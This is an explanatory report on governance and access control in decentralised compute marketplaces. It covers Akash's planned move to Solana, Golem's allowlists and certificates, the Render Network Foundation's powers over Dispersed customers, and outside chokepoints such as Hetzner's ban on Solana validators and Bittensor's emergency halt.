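Greg Osuri, Akash's founder, announced in October 2025 that Akash would give up its own blockchain. The Block's *Akash Network to deprecate its Cosmos chain, begin search for new network* reported that he had not yet named a replacement and would consider blockchains whether or not they were built with Cosmos. Akash Network's *High-level Discussion* invited ideas from the community and promised a public evaluation. In December, Akash Network's *Akash on Shared Security* asked other blockchains for proposals and named Overclock Labs the "primary evaluator".

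The document gives two reasons for the move: securing a separate blockchain ties up a lot of AKT in staking, and maintaining it takes developers away from the marketplace. The savings could be considerable. Daodu reports that Akash projects the whole marketplace would pay Solana 0.075 SOL a day in fees, or about $7 at the early November 2026 price.

Token holders voted on the move to Solana from 26 October to 2 November 2026, a year after Akash's founder, Osuri, had announced that the network would retire its old chain. They could have rejected Solana, but Osuri had set the direction and his company had led the evaluation.

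The vote on Proposal 346 approved only a new version of the AKT token on Solana and a one-way bridge, open for two years, for holders who want to move their tokens. Moving the marketplace requires another vote, although Akash Network's *Akash Announces Migration to Solana* (2026) presents the marketplace itself as moving. Before the marketplace moves, according to Daodu, at least 25 operators must take part in a test of six weeks or more, followed by a 14-day rehearsal. The roadmap's estimated completion date of 31 December 2026 therefore looks very optimistic.

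For now, Akash's validators and voting token holders still control the marketplace. Solana's guide for Cosmos projects explains that Akash keeps its chain running and locks each AKT bridged to Solana, where a program checks proof of the deposit and then issues a matching token.

The bridge could still weaken the old chain. The vote totals and turnout figures imply that about 106 million AKT had voting power in October 2025 and about 89 million in November 2026. At Daodu's price of $0.61, those 89 million AKT are worth roughly $54 million. If holders now unstake tokens to move them to Solana, the remaining stakers will have a larger share of the vote, and an outsider will need less money to buy enough AKT to obstruct the ledger.

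A full move to Solana would change who controls Akash much more. Solana's validators would process Akash's transactions, and AKT holders would have no vote over those validators. Akash's own validators would lose their role and their veto over upgrades. On Solana, whoever holds a program's upgrade authority can replace its code without validators having to install anything. That authority could belong to one company, to several parties who must all sign, or to a voting system that AKT holders control. If Overclock Labs alone held it, the company could change the marketplace's rules, including which wallets may use the marketplace.

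Who holds that authority will therefore matter more than which blockchain Akash uses. The table compares each party's power over a single customer now and after a full move.

| Party | On Akash's own ledger | If the marketplace moves to Solana |
|---|---|---|
| Overclock Labs | Can refuse or stop a Console customer, who can return with their own wallet | The same, plus power to block wallets if it alone holds the upgrade authority |
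| Akash's validators | Can block a wallet if those with over a third of the voting power cooperate | None |
| Token holders | Can approve software that blocks a wallet, but mostly set rules for everyone | Depends on whether their votes control the upgrade authority |

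## Who decides on Golem which jobs a machine will run?

The owner of each Golem machine decides which jobs it runs, usually through settings that the software applies automatically. Unlike Akash, Golem has no ledger of leases, so no validator has to record an agreement before a job can start. But Golem Factory, the company that develops the software, chooses the settings a new provider starts with, so a provider who never changes them is in effect applying the company's policy.

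### From offer to payment

Customers and providers both run a program called Yagna. Golem Network's *Golem overview* explains that a provider publishes an offer describing its machine, and a customer (a "requestor" in Golem's documents) publishes a demand. According to Golem Network's *Unraveling Golem’s The Next Milestone, Part II*, they match only if the offer meets the customer's conditions and the demand meets the provider's, so a machine with 1 GB of memory would not match a demand for 8 GB.

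The customer's copy of Yagna collects offers from the network, compares them with the demand and returns the candidates. The customer's software then sends a proposal to a provider, whose software can accept it, reject it or suggest other terms. Once the two sides settle the terms, the customer sends an agreement and the provider accepts it. Golem Factory sets out this sequence in GAP-31, one of its numbered design papers.

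Unlike a bidder in Akash's auction, a Golem provider can refuse a known image before committing, because the demand identifies the image the customer wants to run. An unfamiliar image is harder to judge, and few providers are likely to interrupt an automatic negotiation to inspect it.

The provider bills the customer in GLM, Golem's token. The customer usually pays on Polygon, a network that makes Ethereum payments cheaper, but can also pay on Ethereum. Payment is the only step that uses a blockchain. The two sides' software exchanges the offers, demands and agreements, so the public cannot see which customers a provider turned away.

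Paying afterwards puts more risk on the provider than Akash's escrow does. Golem Network's release announcement *Golem Yagna 0.12* describes tools that let customers set their own rules for accepting a bill in full or in part. Golem has since added an optional deposit system. According to Golem Network's *Yagna v.0.16.0*, it lets users of a service built on Golem pay the providers through a smart contract, while the service's owner arranges the computing.

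If a provider switches off its machine during a job, the customer's software can at least respond quickly. The tools that came with Yagna 0.12 regularly check whether a service is still running, and a developer can program them to restart a failed service with another provider.

### Is there a central server?

In the GAP-31 sequence, the customer's own copy of Yagna matches the customer with providers, and Golem's documents do not describe a central server that does this. But the offers have to reach that copy, and this may depend on computers that somebody else runs.

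Many home computers sit behind routers that block incoming connections. A relay gets around this by passing messages between two other computers. Golem Network's *golem-node*, the description of a packaged version of Yagna, lists a "hybrid" peer-to-peer network and relays as still in progress. If many machines depended on the same relay, its owner could cut them off from new customers. Golem Factory's *ya-relay* (2021) makes the relay code public, so other people could run their own relays.

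The network also excludes old software. In November 2026, Golem Network stated on its statistics page that versions of Yagna older than 0.17.7 were "no longer allowed on the network". It did not explain how the exclusion works. The rule shows that Golem's developers can set a condition for taking part, but it is a poor way to target one customer because it affects everyone with old software and a provider can return by updating.

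A similar split happened earlier, with Yagna 0.12. Upgraded machines moved to a new subnet, a separate section of the network, and could no longer trade with machines on older versions. The older subnets stayed open, but Golem Factory stopped developing them.

People who object to the company's rules could start their own network. Golem Network's *Golem Service Bus (a.k.a. GSB)* gives instructions for compiling a "central net", a message router for a separate subnet. Persuading enough providers and customers to join would be harder.

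### What a program may reach on the internet

A program on a Golem machine reaches the internet through the provider's connection, so if it attacks a website, the attack comes from the provider's internet address. Golem Network worried that unlimited access would make Golem a "dream-come-true platform for botnets" (groups of computers that an attacker controls remotely), so it gave providers several ways to limit access.

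A provider can block internet access, limit it to addresses on its allowlist, or allow it without restriction. Golem Network's *Accessing the Internet from Golem providers* explains that the provider can choose separately for each of the groups below. The last column shows one possible set of choices.

| Group | What the provider checks | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Any customer | Whether the requested addresses are permitted | Allowlist only |
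| A signed program | Whether someone the provider trusts has signed it | Unrestricted |
| A customer with a trusted certificate | Whether someone the provider trusts vouches for the customer | Unrestricted |

All the groups share one allowlist on each machine, so any address a provider adds for signed programs is also available to other customers who have allowlist access.

A new provider starts with access to the default allowlist switched on. Golem Network's *Outbound Networking* warns that opening the whole internet to everyone carries the same risk as running an exit node on Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. An exit node is the last computer in the chain, so users' activity appears to come from its owner's address. Golem Network adds that providers may get more work if they allow unrestricted access and less if they switch access off.

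### How the manifest works

A customer whose program needs the internet must attach a manifest, a file that declares what the program is and what it will do. Golem Network gives the example of a program that looks up the price of GLM on CoinGecko, a site that tracks token prices.

In the manifest, the customer gives the image's location and hash, and lists the commands that the customer may run, either word for word or as patterns, and the internet addresses that the program may contact. The secure and ordinary versions of a web address count as separate entries, according to GAP-4, Golem Factory's design paper for this part of the manifest. If the customer lists no commands, the software permits only those that deploy, start and terminate the program.

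The customer's manifest must either list addresses or request unrestricted access. If it does both or neither, it is invalid and the provider should allow no connections. GAP-4 records a flaw in some versions of Yagna, which could give a signed program unrestricted access when the manifest did neither. Golem Factory described this as unintended and said future releases would not allow it.

The provider's software compares the requested addresses with its allowlist. CoinGecko is not on the default list in Golem Network's provider guide, so a provider using that list would reject the example as it stands. The customer could then supply a signature from someone the provider trusts or ask the provider to add the address. Golem Network's *Computation Payload Manifest* explains that the provider's software traces such a signature to a certificate in its keystore, which holds the certificates the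 provider has chosen to trust. If every address is already on the allowlist, the customer doesn't need a signature.

Once the job starts, the software checks the customer's commands and the program's connections against the manifest. If the price program tried to contact an address the customer had not declared, the software would block the connection, even if the provider trusted the program.

These checks protect other people's websites better than they control what a machine computes. A customer can send files directly from their own computer, so a program can train a model or write malware without internet access. The default list also includes GitHub, Dropbox's download site and a gateway to IPFS, a file-sharing network, which all serve files uploaded by the public. A customer could probably fetch almost any program or dataset from one of them. The manifest also allows patterns, so a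 customer can write one that matches nearly any command. A provider who wants to know what is running would have to inspect the program itself.

### The influence of a default list

Golem Factory maintains the default allowlist and says it applies strict requirements. The example in the provider guide has 23 entries, mostly for code, software images or blockchain services. Seven of the entries are under Golem's own domain. Golem Factory cannot make a provider keep any of them, because the provider can add or delete an address with a single command.

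The default still makes some jobs much easier to place than others. A program that needs GitHub can run on any suitable machine with the standard list, but a customer whose program needs an unlisted address has to find a provider willing to make an exception. Golem Network advises such customers to post a request in the providers' channel on Discord, a chat service, so that each provider can weigh the extra income against the risk.

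Golem Network's *Enabling Outbound Networking for Golem dApps* warns that a job no provider accepts will stay pending until one trusts the customer's certificate. Golem Factory hasn't refused the customer, and any provider is free to accept the job, but for a customer who needs a machine that afternoon, the result may be much the same as a refusal.

This influence depends on how many providers edit their lists. A provider who runs machines as a business has a reason to study each request, but someone renting out a spare laptop for a small income may never open the settings, especially after reading the warning about Tor.

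One entry on the list, a pattern that matches every address ending in .dev.golem.network, gives Golem Factory more direct influence. The company runs a server at one of these addresses that fetches software packages from PyPI, the main public library of Python code, which is not itself among the 23 entries. Golem Factory could set up another server under the same domain to give programs access to some other site, and providers that kept the pattern would not need to change their lists. It could also switch off the PyPI server, which would stop programs from downloading packages through it. Customers can avoid this dependence by including the packages in the image.

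Golem Factory has a similar advantage with signatures. A new provider's keystore contains only Golem Factory's certificate, so every provider with the standard keystore recognises the company's signature on programs it approves. Anyone else who wants to approve programs must first persuade providers to import another certificate.

### Certificates and node descriptors

In GAP-25, the design paper on certificates, Golem Factory argued that any party could win providers' trust and issue certificates, but that this could be difficult, so the company had to be "at least the initial source of trust". This is a sensible way to start a network of strangers, but it also makes the company's approval the easiest to use.

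The design limits what a certificate holder can pass on. A company with permission to reach two addresses cannot issue a certificate that covers a third, and any certificate it does issue cannot outlast its own. Golem Factory also advised against giving outsiders the "all" permission, because it would cover any features Golem added later.

GAP-31 added node descriptors, which certify a customer's node (the customer's copy of the Golem software) rather than a program. Before that, a provider could relax its restrictions only for particular addresses or approved programs. A signature on a program covers only one image, so a developer who changed the image would need a new signature. With a node descriptor, a trusted customer can change programs freely.

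To get a descriptor, the customer sends the node's identifier to a certificate holder. The certificate holder decides what to allow and for how long, then signs the descriptor. The customer attaches it to each demand. The provider's software checks the signature, the dates and the permissions, and makes sure the manifest requires nothing beyond what the descriptor allows. Golem's matching system takes no part in these checks. Older provider software ignores descriptors, and each provider decides whether to serve customers who have none.

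Golem Factory called this Golem's "first KYC solution", but it is much weaker than a bank's identity check. The certificate format requires only the holder's display name and email address. The issuer is supposed to verify them, but anyone can be an issuer. Golem Network's *How to Use golem-cert-companion for Outbound Networking on Golem* describes a tool that lets customers create and sign their own certificates. A self-signed certificate helps a provider recognise a returning customer, but does not prove who that customer is.

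Such a certificate has no effect until a provider imports it. The import command in Golem Network's guide lets the certificate's holder reach any address, within the limits that the customer's own files declare. A provider who copies the command after a friendly message on Discord may be giving a stranger this broad access. GAP-5, Golem Factory's paper on signed programs, warns that people may add trusted authorities without realising the danger.

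Certificates could also be used to exclude people. If most providers insisted on a descriptor from the same few issuers, those issuers could withhold computing capacity across much of Golem by refusing to sign descriptors, or by issuing short-lived ones and declining to renew them. For now, providers using the default settings serve customers without a descriptor.

### Golem in 2026

Golem is still used and maintained, but AI no longer appears to be its main focus. In its 2026 timeline, Golem Network lists a security review of the provider software, which it commissioned because AI was helping people find vulnerabilities faster. Much of the timeline concerns Arkiv, a separate database project.

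The number of machines is harder to establish. A sample in Golem Network's documentation for its statistics service, apparently from 2021, shows 521 providers online with a total of 6,381 processor cores. The sample is too old to indicate how many providers Golem has in 2026, and it does not count GPUs.

The most substantial GPU project of the year was a short trial with Salad, a cloud company that rents computing from machine owners around the world. Chainwire (2026) published the announcement on 13 January. Salad hoped Golem's payments and software could replace some of the centralised services it used to bill customers and reward owners. According to a notice on Salad's code repository, the integration ended on 20 March.

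Salad built a dashboard to record GPU hours and payments during the trial. It found the paying wallets by following transfers from the one master wallet that funded them all, so the payments it tracked are weak evidence of how many independent customers want to rent GPUs on Golem.

Golem has a USB drive for GPU owners that starts a computer with everything it needs to join as a provider, according to Golem Network's *AI/GPU Roadmap Spotlight*. An early version of Golem-Workers, a tool that gives customers direct access to GPUs, followed in September 2024, according to Golem Network's blog. But in April 2026, the project's page for AI developers, *Democratizing Open-Source AI Development for Every Visionary*, still showed a 2024 roadmap with several items marked "coming soon". The roadmap scheduled tests of machines with more than one GPU for the end of 2024.

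## What control do the Render Network's foundation and software company keep?

The Render Network Foundation can keep any customer off Dispersed, Render's marketplace for AI and general computing, even though other people own the machines. It also decides which machines may join. A customer turned away by the company behind Akash or Golem can still deal directly with providers, but Dispersed's terms forbid this. OTOY, the software company that founded Render, runs the network's largest service for rendering images.

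### From OTOY to a foundation

OTOY makes OctaneRender, a program that turns a three-dimensional scene into realistic images by calculating how light moves through it. This work is easy to divide because each frame of an animation can go to a different computer. According to Render Network's knowledge base, OTOY's founder, Jules Urbach, conceived the network in 2009. Its first public token sale took place in October 2017, and the network opened to the public in April 2020.

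In 2023 OTOY handed stewardship of the network to the Render Network Foundation, a not-for-profit body in the Cayman Islands. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists its duties, including running votes on proposals, overseeing payments to providers (Render calls them "node operators") and bringing in new machines. An IQ.wiki entry adds that the founders gave the foundation control of the core code repositories and the Render brand.

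OTOY is still closely involved. It runs the rendering service at rendernetwork.com, and the Render Network Foundation's governance guide lists OTOY's chief operating officer, Trevor Harries-Jones, as a director alongside two independent professionals. The guide appears to date from 2023, so the board may have changed.

### How a rendering job reaches a machine

An artist using OctaneRender exports the scene as an ORBX file, which contains the models, textures and settings. According to Render Network's technical description, the provider's software includes a version of Octane, so it can render the file without the program the artist used to make the scene. The network also supports two other rendering programs, Blender Cycles and Redshift.

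The artist then chooses a payment method and one of three tiers: Economy, Standard or Performance. Render Network's *Select RNDR Tier* says a scene of up to 1 GB can go to at most 25, 50 or 100 machines, depending on the tier, while a 5 GB scene can go to at most 20 in any tier.

After a customer picks a tier, the network's software chooses the machines. Render Network's *Job Assignment* explains that the software groups machines by priority, benchmark results and reputation. Customers also have reputation scores, which stop those without a good record from clogging the queue, according to Render Network's *Reputation Score*. A customer with a low score may therefore get less capacity, even though nobody has formally refused the job.

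While a job runs, the software compares each machine's output with what its hardware should be able to produce. If the difference is large, the software can send the work to another machine, according to Render Network's *Governance and Incentives*.

The network keeps 5% of an artist's payment as a fee. The rest goes towards buying RENDER, the network's token, which the network then "burns", or permanently removes from circulation. Providers receive newly issued RENDER instead of the artist's money, and the foundation oversees these payments. A provider therefore depends on the network for both jobs and income.

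The RENDER token also has a freeze authority, a key whose holder can stop a particular account from moving its tokens. The foundation describes it as a safeguard against faults in the software that converts old tokens to new ones, and has no plans to remove it. Freezing an account would mainly hurt providers and customers who pay in RENDER, with little effect on customers who pay by card.

### Who runs the job-assignment software?

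Render's manuals describe "the network" as assigning jobs, but they don't identify who runs the software that does this. OTOY is the most likely operator for jobs sent through its own website. On Dispersed, the foundation is legally responsible for assigning jobs, because "the Network" in the terms means the foundation wherever a legal entity is required. The terms don't specify whose engineers run the servers.

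The job-assignment code does not appear to be public. Render Network's *About* page refers to an "open-source protocol", and the network has a public code repository, but the repository that Dispersed's terms direct readers to holds governance proposals. The terms forbid customers from reverse-engineering the software or running their own service to match customers with machines. A customer the foundation has excluded therefore has no equivalent of Console Air, the version of Akash's website that anyone can run.

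An annex to the terms lists more than 1,800 open-source packages behind Dispersed's websites and states that they are "used server side, and not distributed to end users". Using open-source parts does not make the service itself open source. One package is a tool for setting up machines on Amazon's cloud, which suggests that Dispersed may partly depend on Amazon.

### Suspending a Dispersed customer

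According to Dispersed (2026), the foundation launched the marketplace, originally called the Render Compute Network, after token holders approved two proposals, RNP-019 and RNP-021. Customers use it to run AI models and other programs directly on providers' machines through Docker or Kubernetes, two common tools for packaging and managing software. With this direct access, a malicious program could steal providers' data or damage their hardware.

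The customer terms of Dispersed (2026), in force since 21 May, give each customer one account for all their jobs. Either the foundation or a provider can suspend a customer immediately if it suspects misuse, "in their sole and absolute discretion". Misuse means using a provider's machine for anything other than a permitted job, and suspected intent is enough. Neither the foundation nor the provider has to produce evidence, and the customer gives up any claim for the resulting losses.

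Suspension by a provider is less serious than suspension by the foundation. The clause covers access to the provider's computer "and/or the Network", but in practice a provider can probably cut off only its own machine. If the foundation suspends the account, the customer loses every machine at once. A company running a chatbot on 50 GPUs in 50 different homes would then be in much the same position as Railway was when Google suspended Railway's account.

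Another clause, in the middle of a long disclaimer in capital letters, lets the foundation limit or disable a customer's access "for any reason and without notice". The foundation can also end a single job, in which case it must email the customer and refund the payment if it acted without cause. The customer terms don't define "cause", so the foundation has a lot of freedom in deciding who gets a refund.

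Ordinary cloud companies often reserve similar powers, and the terms don't show how often the foundation uses them. But under these terms, spreading the machines among many owners gives a Dispersed customer no contractual protection against losing access to all of them.

### Payment, identity and complaints

Customers pay by credit card, debit card, gift card or a similar method unless the foundation agrees otherwise, and they must keep a valid payment method on file. If a payment fails, the foundation can suspend service until the customer pays in full, so card companies also have some power over access.

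The terms also require the customer's legal name, email address, nationality and home address. The foundation can ask for identity documents and suspend anyone who doesn't provide them. It is less clear how often the foundation checks customers. The provider terms of Dispersed (2026), in force since 6 May, promise "reasonable efforts" to check customers before admitting them, but in the same document the foundation refuses to guarantee that anyone has vetted them.

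Even a light identity check makes a ban harder to evade than on Akash, where a blocked customer can open a new wallet. A customer banned from Dispersed would need another name, probably another card, and possibly a false document.

Customers must also promise to obey American sanctions and export controls, and the European Union's controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The terms mention export restrictions on "AI-related compute power". The privacy notice for providers lists sanctions screening and law enforcement requests among the foundation's reasons for using personal data.

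Cayman Islands law governs the contract. A customer with a complaint must first write to the foundation and allow 30 days for a settlement. Most disputes then go to a single arbitrator in Grand Cayman, who hears claims under $50,000 by telephone or video. The terms mention a right to opt out of arbitration but give no instructions for doing so. They limit total liability to $1,000, except for gross negligence, fraud, deliberate misconduct and anything else for which the law forbids a limit.

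A Dispersed customer could wait a month before beginning arbitration, so the process offers little help to a customer whose business has stopped. Nayara Energy, by contrast, obtained a court order requiring SAP to restore its services.

### Admitting machines

To take jobs on Dispersed, machine owners must fill in an application, run a speed and performance test, and join a waitlist. In its *Render Compute Network GPU Compute Node Waitlist FAQ*, Render Network requires a GPU from an approved list, at least 64 GB of memory and a fast internet connection, and warns applicants that they may not get a place. Until 21 May 2026, the marketplace accepted providers only from the United States and Canada.

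The provider terms allow only machines that the foundation has approved from the waitlist. They also forbid providers to offer machines rented from somebody else unless the foundation authorises it. The customer terms prohibit access to machines that the foundation has not authorised. A customer and a provider who used Dispersed's software without the foundation's approval would therefore both be breaking their contracts.

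Rendering providers also face a queue. According to Render Network's *How to get started as a Node Operator*, they submit an interest form and wait for the Render team to contact them.

An approved Dispersed provider obtains an API key, a code that identifies the provider to the service, and registers the machine with a program called disNet. Dispersed's *Quick Start Guide for Node Operators* explains that the machine then waits for the network to send it jobs. To earn the reward for a job, the provider must accept it when it arrives, start immediately and keep going until it ends. Stopping early also lowers the provider's reputation score. The network or the customer can end the job at any time without telling the provider.

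Under the terms, providers are responsible for monitoring what customers do on their machines, but must not copy, keep or try to access any of a customer's job data. A provider might notice a program sending a suspicious amount of internet traffic, but would find it hard to check, without breaking the terms, whether a model was being trained for a harmful purpose.

The foundation has even more control over large orders. Render Network Foundation's *RNP-021* (2025) added data-centre GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, to a scheme built around consumer graphics cards. The November 2025 draft limited the first places to "verified operators" and let the foundation set customer prices until an auction system was ready. It also let the foundation rent blocks of GPUs on the open market to fill particular orders.

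If a customer asked for 200 H100s for a week, for example, the foundation would find them and pass them on, much like a reseller. If it refused, the customer would have to find enough machines among Dispersed's ordinary providers, who might not have them. OTOY is also a party to this arrangement, because the draft committed it to using the new capacity for its own AI image and video service.

### What token holders can change

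Render makes its rules through Render Network Proposals, or RNPs. Each RENDER token carries one vote. Render Network's guide describes the process:

| Stage | Who decides | What the proposal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial screening | An administrator or moderator | Approval as a suitable proposal |
| First vote, 72 hours | Token holders | A simple majority |
| Review, up to 21 days | The Render team | An internal vote that it is ready |
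| Final vote, six days | Token holders | A majority, with 25% of all tokens taking part |
| Cooling-off period, two days | The foundation's directors | No rejection by a majority of directors |

The directors can reject an approved proposal if they reasonably conclude that it would break the law, breach a contract or harm the foundation. Harm includes damage to its reputation, which the directors judge at their "sole discretion". They can also reject a proposal that is too vague. Render Network Foundation's *Governance* page also allows proposals to be removed before the final vote if they don't represent the network's "mission or values".

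In May 2024, Blockchain.News' *Render Network Proposes Amendments to RNP-000 and Final Votes for RNP-013* reported a plan to drop the team review and lower the required turnout to 15%. The guide still describes the old rules, so either the plan failed or the guide is out of date.

Few token holders seem to vote for or against proposals. In the final vote on RNP-005 in 2023, 1.8 million tokens were cast in favour and 74 against, according to Render Network's Telegram channel. According to the foundation's guide, partners alone had received, or were about to receive, 158 million tokens, so a 25% quorum required at least 39.5 million, more than 20 times the number cast in favour. According to the channel, the treasury wallet abstained, which "helped meet the quorum" because abstentions count towards turnout.

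The vote on RNP-019, which led to Dispersed, looks similar. Render Network (2025) announced about 2.9 million votes in favour and 7,100 against, without giving the number of abstentions. Those votes alone would not have met even a 15% quorum, so if either quorum rule applied, most of the turnout must have been abstentions.

The foundation presumably controls the treasury wallet. If so, it could let a popular proposal fail by not taking part. A proposal to limit the foundation's power to suspend customers would therefore need the foundation's cooperation at several stages, even if most token holders supported it.

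Token holders can elect and remove directors, and the bylaws make token holders' decisions prevail over the foundation's unless Cayman law requires otherwise. An ordinary cloud company's customers have no comparable powers. But replacing the board is a slow way to help one suspended customer, and the directors owe token holders no fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put their interests first.

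The directors can act without a vote on anything that doesn't contradict an approved proposal or the foundation's rules, so they would not need a vote to close an account. If they see an immediate security threat, they can meet without reasonable notice or a quorum, and delay publishing the minutes until they judge the threat has passed. A majority of them can also change the token's economic settings at such a meeting.

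### Is Render decentralised?

The foundation calls itself "a self-governing, decentralized system" in which every community member can propose and vote on changes. Its guide presents it as a first step towards a decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that its token holders run collectively. Dispersed also argues that having machines in many places makes the network more resilient and less dependent on one region.

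The practical argument is sound for the machines, because others can take over the work if one provider's house loses power. The claim about voting is partly true, though moderators, the Render team and the directors can all stop a proposal. Neither argument covers access. Although many people own the machines on Dispersed, one foundation decides who may use them, so control of access is centralised.

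| | Ordinary cloud company | Dispersed | Akash, using one's own wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines? | Usually the company | Many owners, and firms that rent blocks to the foundation | Many owners |
| Who admits machines? | The company | The foundation | Owners can start bidding themselves |
| Who chooses the machine? | The company's software | The network's software, using the GPU type the customer wants | The customer, from the bids |
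| Who can exclude a customer from every machine? | The company | The foundation | Validators with over a third of the voting power, if they cooperate |
| How could the customer return? | By getting the account restored | By getting the account restored | By opening a new wallet |

There is a good case for some central control. People who rent out home computers to strangers need protection from malicious customers, and the foundation can cut off an attacker everywhere at once, whereas many providers working separately would detect the attacker too late. This justifies quick suspension for a suspected attack, but not a power to remove customers for any reason, and the foundation could still offer suspended customers a prompt appeal.

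A customer whom Dispersed excludes may still find machines elsewhere under the Render name. Salad, the cloud company whose trial with Golem ended in March 2026, has won a token vote to join Render as a separate "exclusive subnet". In *RNP-023 Approved*, Miles put Salad's network at 60,000 active machines a day and promised that its cloud products would "continue to operate exactly as they do today". Salad will move its payments to RENDER but presumably keep its own customer accounts. Unless Salad and the foundation agree to share their bans, Salad would decide for itself whether to accept someone who had lost a Dispersed account.

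## What outside the marketplace can cut a customer off, and has it happened?

A customer can lose its machines even if every provider is willing to serve it. Providers need chips, electricity and an internet connection, the program's image has to be stored somewhere, and payments often pass through companies outside the marketplace. Some of these outsiders can act against a single customer, for example by declining a card. Others, such as data centres, usually deal only with the provider, so they are more likely to cut off everyone who shares a machine.

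| Outside party | One customer | One provider | The whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker or seller | No | Can refuse new chips | Can shrink supply, but slowly |
| Data centre or internet company | Rarely, because it sees only the provider | Can disconnect it at once | Only if most machines or a central service depend on it |
| Image store | Can delete an image or close an account | Can refuse its downloads | An outage delays new jobs that need the store |
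| Domain registrar | No | No | Can take down a website that customers rely on |
| Card processor | Can decline a card | Rarely, because most earn tokens | Can drop the website's operator, which stops all card payments |
| Issuer of digital dollars | Can freeze a balance | Can freeze a balance | Only if the market depends on that currency |
| Ledger | Can exclude a wallet if enough validators cooperate | The same | Can halt altogether |

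### Hosts, stores and payment companies

Chip sellers have the least immediate power. A seller can refuse to sell to a provider, and export law can forbid a sale, but chips already in the provider's machines normally keep working. If sellers stopped supplying marketplaces altogether, capacity would shrink over several years as old chips failed or became too slow.

A data centre can cut a customer off in minutes. Hetzner, a large German hosting company, lets its customers sublet their servers, so someone could rent a machine there and offer it on Akash. Under Hetzner's general terms of October 2021 (*Allgemeine Geschäftsbedingungen*), the person who rented the server remains fully liable for whatever the subtenant does. If an Akash customer used the machine to attack a website, Hetzner could end the contract and lock the server without warning, which would also cut off everyone else running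 a program on it.

Lesser offences can also breach a hosting company's terms. Hetzner's *Cloud and vServer Service Agreement* prohibits mining cryptocurrency and scanning others' networks, and an Akash customer could do either on a rented server before the provider noticed. People who rent out their home computers run a similar risk with their internet companies, which is a good reason for Golem's limits on outgoing connections.

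Akash advises customers who can't tolerate interruptions to run copies with two providers. This protects them from being cut off by a host only if the two providers use different hosts. Two providers with different names and prices could easily be renting space in the same building.

If a store deletes a program's image, copies that are already running are usually unaffected. The customer finds out when they try to start the program somewhere else, perhaps just after a provider has evicted it. Keeping the image in a second store protects against this and costs little.

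Losing a web domain hurts some marketplaces much more than others. Akash customers with their own wallets can still use the command-line program or run Console Air themselves, but Dispersed's customers have no permitted substitute for its website. The GPU marketplace io.net relies on an ordinary cloud company for part of its service. IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, notes from a public question session, mentions restrictions on io.net's website after a move to DigitalOcean.

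Customers who pay by card on the main Akash Console or Dispersed depend on card companies. Customers who pay in tokens don't, but they may depend on digital dollars, which are tokens that a company promises to exchange for real dollars. That company may be able to freeze the balance at a particular address. A freeze would not stop an Akash job whose escrow was already full, but it could prevent the customer from buying more credit. A customer can easily get around a provider's blocklist by opening a new wallet, but that would not recover frozen money.

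### Hetzner's ban on Solana

In November 2022 Hetzner abruptly blocked every Solana validator on its servers. It had given some warning. The Block's *Host of 10% of Ethereum nodes prohibits crypto usage, discussing consequences* (2022) reported on 26 August that Hetzner considered running even one blockchain node a breach of its terms, and was deciding what to do about its many Ethereum customers. A node is any computer that keeps a copy of the ledger, so validators count as nodes. The October 2021 terms ban mining but don't mention nodes, so a validator operator who had read only the terms could reasonably have felt safe.

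About ten weeks later, Hetzner blocked Solana validators' access to its servers. CryptoSlate's *Cloud service provider Hetzner blocks access for Solana validators over TOS breach* (2022) described a screenshot, shared on 2 November, in which Hetzner told a validator to remove its Solana software if it wanted its account unlocked. According to the Solana Foundation (2023), more than 1,000 validators with 20% of the network's active stake went offline within hours. The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access* put their share of the stake at 22%.

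Solana kept running. Nearly all the validators were running again in other companies' data centres within a few days, and almost all the stake returned within a few weeks.

Solana, like Akash, needs validators with about two-thirds of the stake to confirm blocks, and validators with nearly 80% stayed online. But DAIC Capital's *Akash Network (AKT)* reports that Greg Osuri, Akash's founder, has said as many as 42% of Solana's nodes were on Hetzner, and the Solana Foundation's own numbers suggest a similar share of validators. Solana survived partly because the validators at Hetzner tended to hold less stake than the others.

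A few hosting companies may therefore have more power over a ledger than its long list of validators suggests. In early 2023, by the Solana Foundation's count, at least 31 validators would have had to cooperate to halt Solana. Three hosting companies acting together could have done the same. According to DAIC Capital, about 65% of Ethereum's nodes in July 2024 were also hosted by just four companies, Amazon, Google, Hetzner and the French company OVH.

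Osuri has used Hetzner's ban as an argument for Akash. He has a point, since a customer evicted by one provider can lease from another without opening a new account. But each provider may itself rent from a company that can evict it, and a compute customer would find it harder to move than Solana's validators did. A validator can download the ledger again from any other validator, while files left on an Akash provider's disk are lost when the lease ends.

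### Bittensor's emergency halt

Bittensor is a network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for contributing AI models and computing. On 2 July 2024 a thief began emptying users' wallets, and the Opentensor Foundation, which maintained the network, stopped all transactions. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the foundation's timeline. The theft began at 19:06 UTC, the foundation noticed unusual transfers at 19:26, and at 19:41 it put the validators behind a firewall so that no other computer could connect to the ledger.

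The foundation took 15 minutes to halt the whole network. This was probably the right choice while money was being stolen, though it cut off honest users along with the thief. But a supposedly decentralised network could not have stopped so quickly unless one organisation controlled its validators' connections or could count on the validators to cooperate immediately.

Restarting took much longer. By the morning of 4 July, American time, the ledger had recorded no transactions for about 35 hours. The foundation was still checking its code and planned to reopen the ledger gradually.

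The operators of a bridge between Bittensor and Ethereum acted even faster. Manifold, a Bittensor company, says in *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) that it heard of the theft at 19:27 and had shut the bridge with its partners by 19:31. The thief had already moved 3,000 TAO across, but another 10,000 TAO arrived after the shutdown and went no further.

The thief got in through a weakness outside the ledger. In May someone had used leaked credentials to upload a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, the Python package repository that programs on Golem also use. The fake version sent users' secret keys to the attacker. Halting the ledger stopped the transfers, but the attacker still had the keys, so the foundation told victims to open new wallets. The same attack could work against customers or providers of a compute marketplace on any ledger.

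### What a halted ledger does to a job

More recently, the MANTRA ledger, which shares some of its software origins with Akash's, also halted. The Block's *MANTRA freezes all transactions and network following unspecified incident* (2026) reported the freeze on 21 August. MANTRA's developers had found a flaw in a module from the Cosmos family of software, according to the news-summary site AskFuzz, and the ledger restarted with all balances unchanged at about 05:30 UTC on 22 August, after validators installed a fix.

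Akash halts its ledger for upgrades, as it did in October 2025. If something goes wrong, Akash Network asks validators to resolve it in a Discord channel. A Discord outage at the same time would make this harder.

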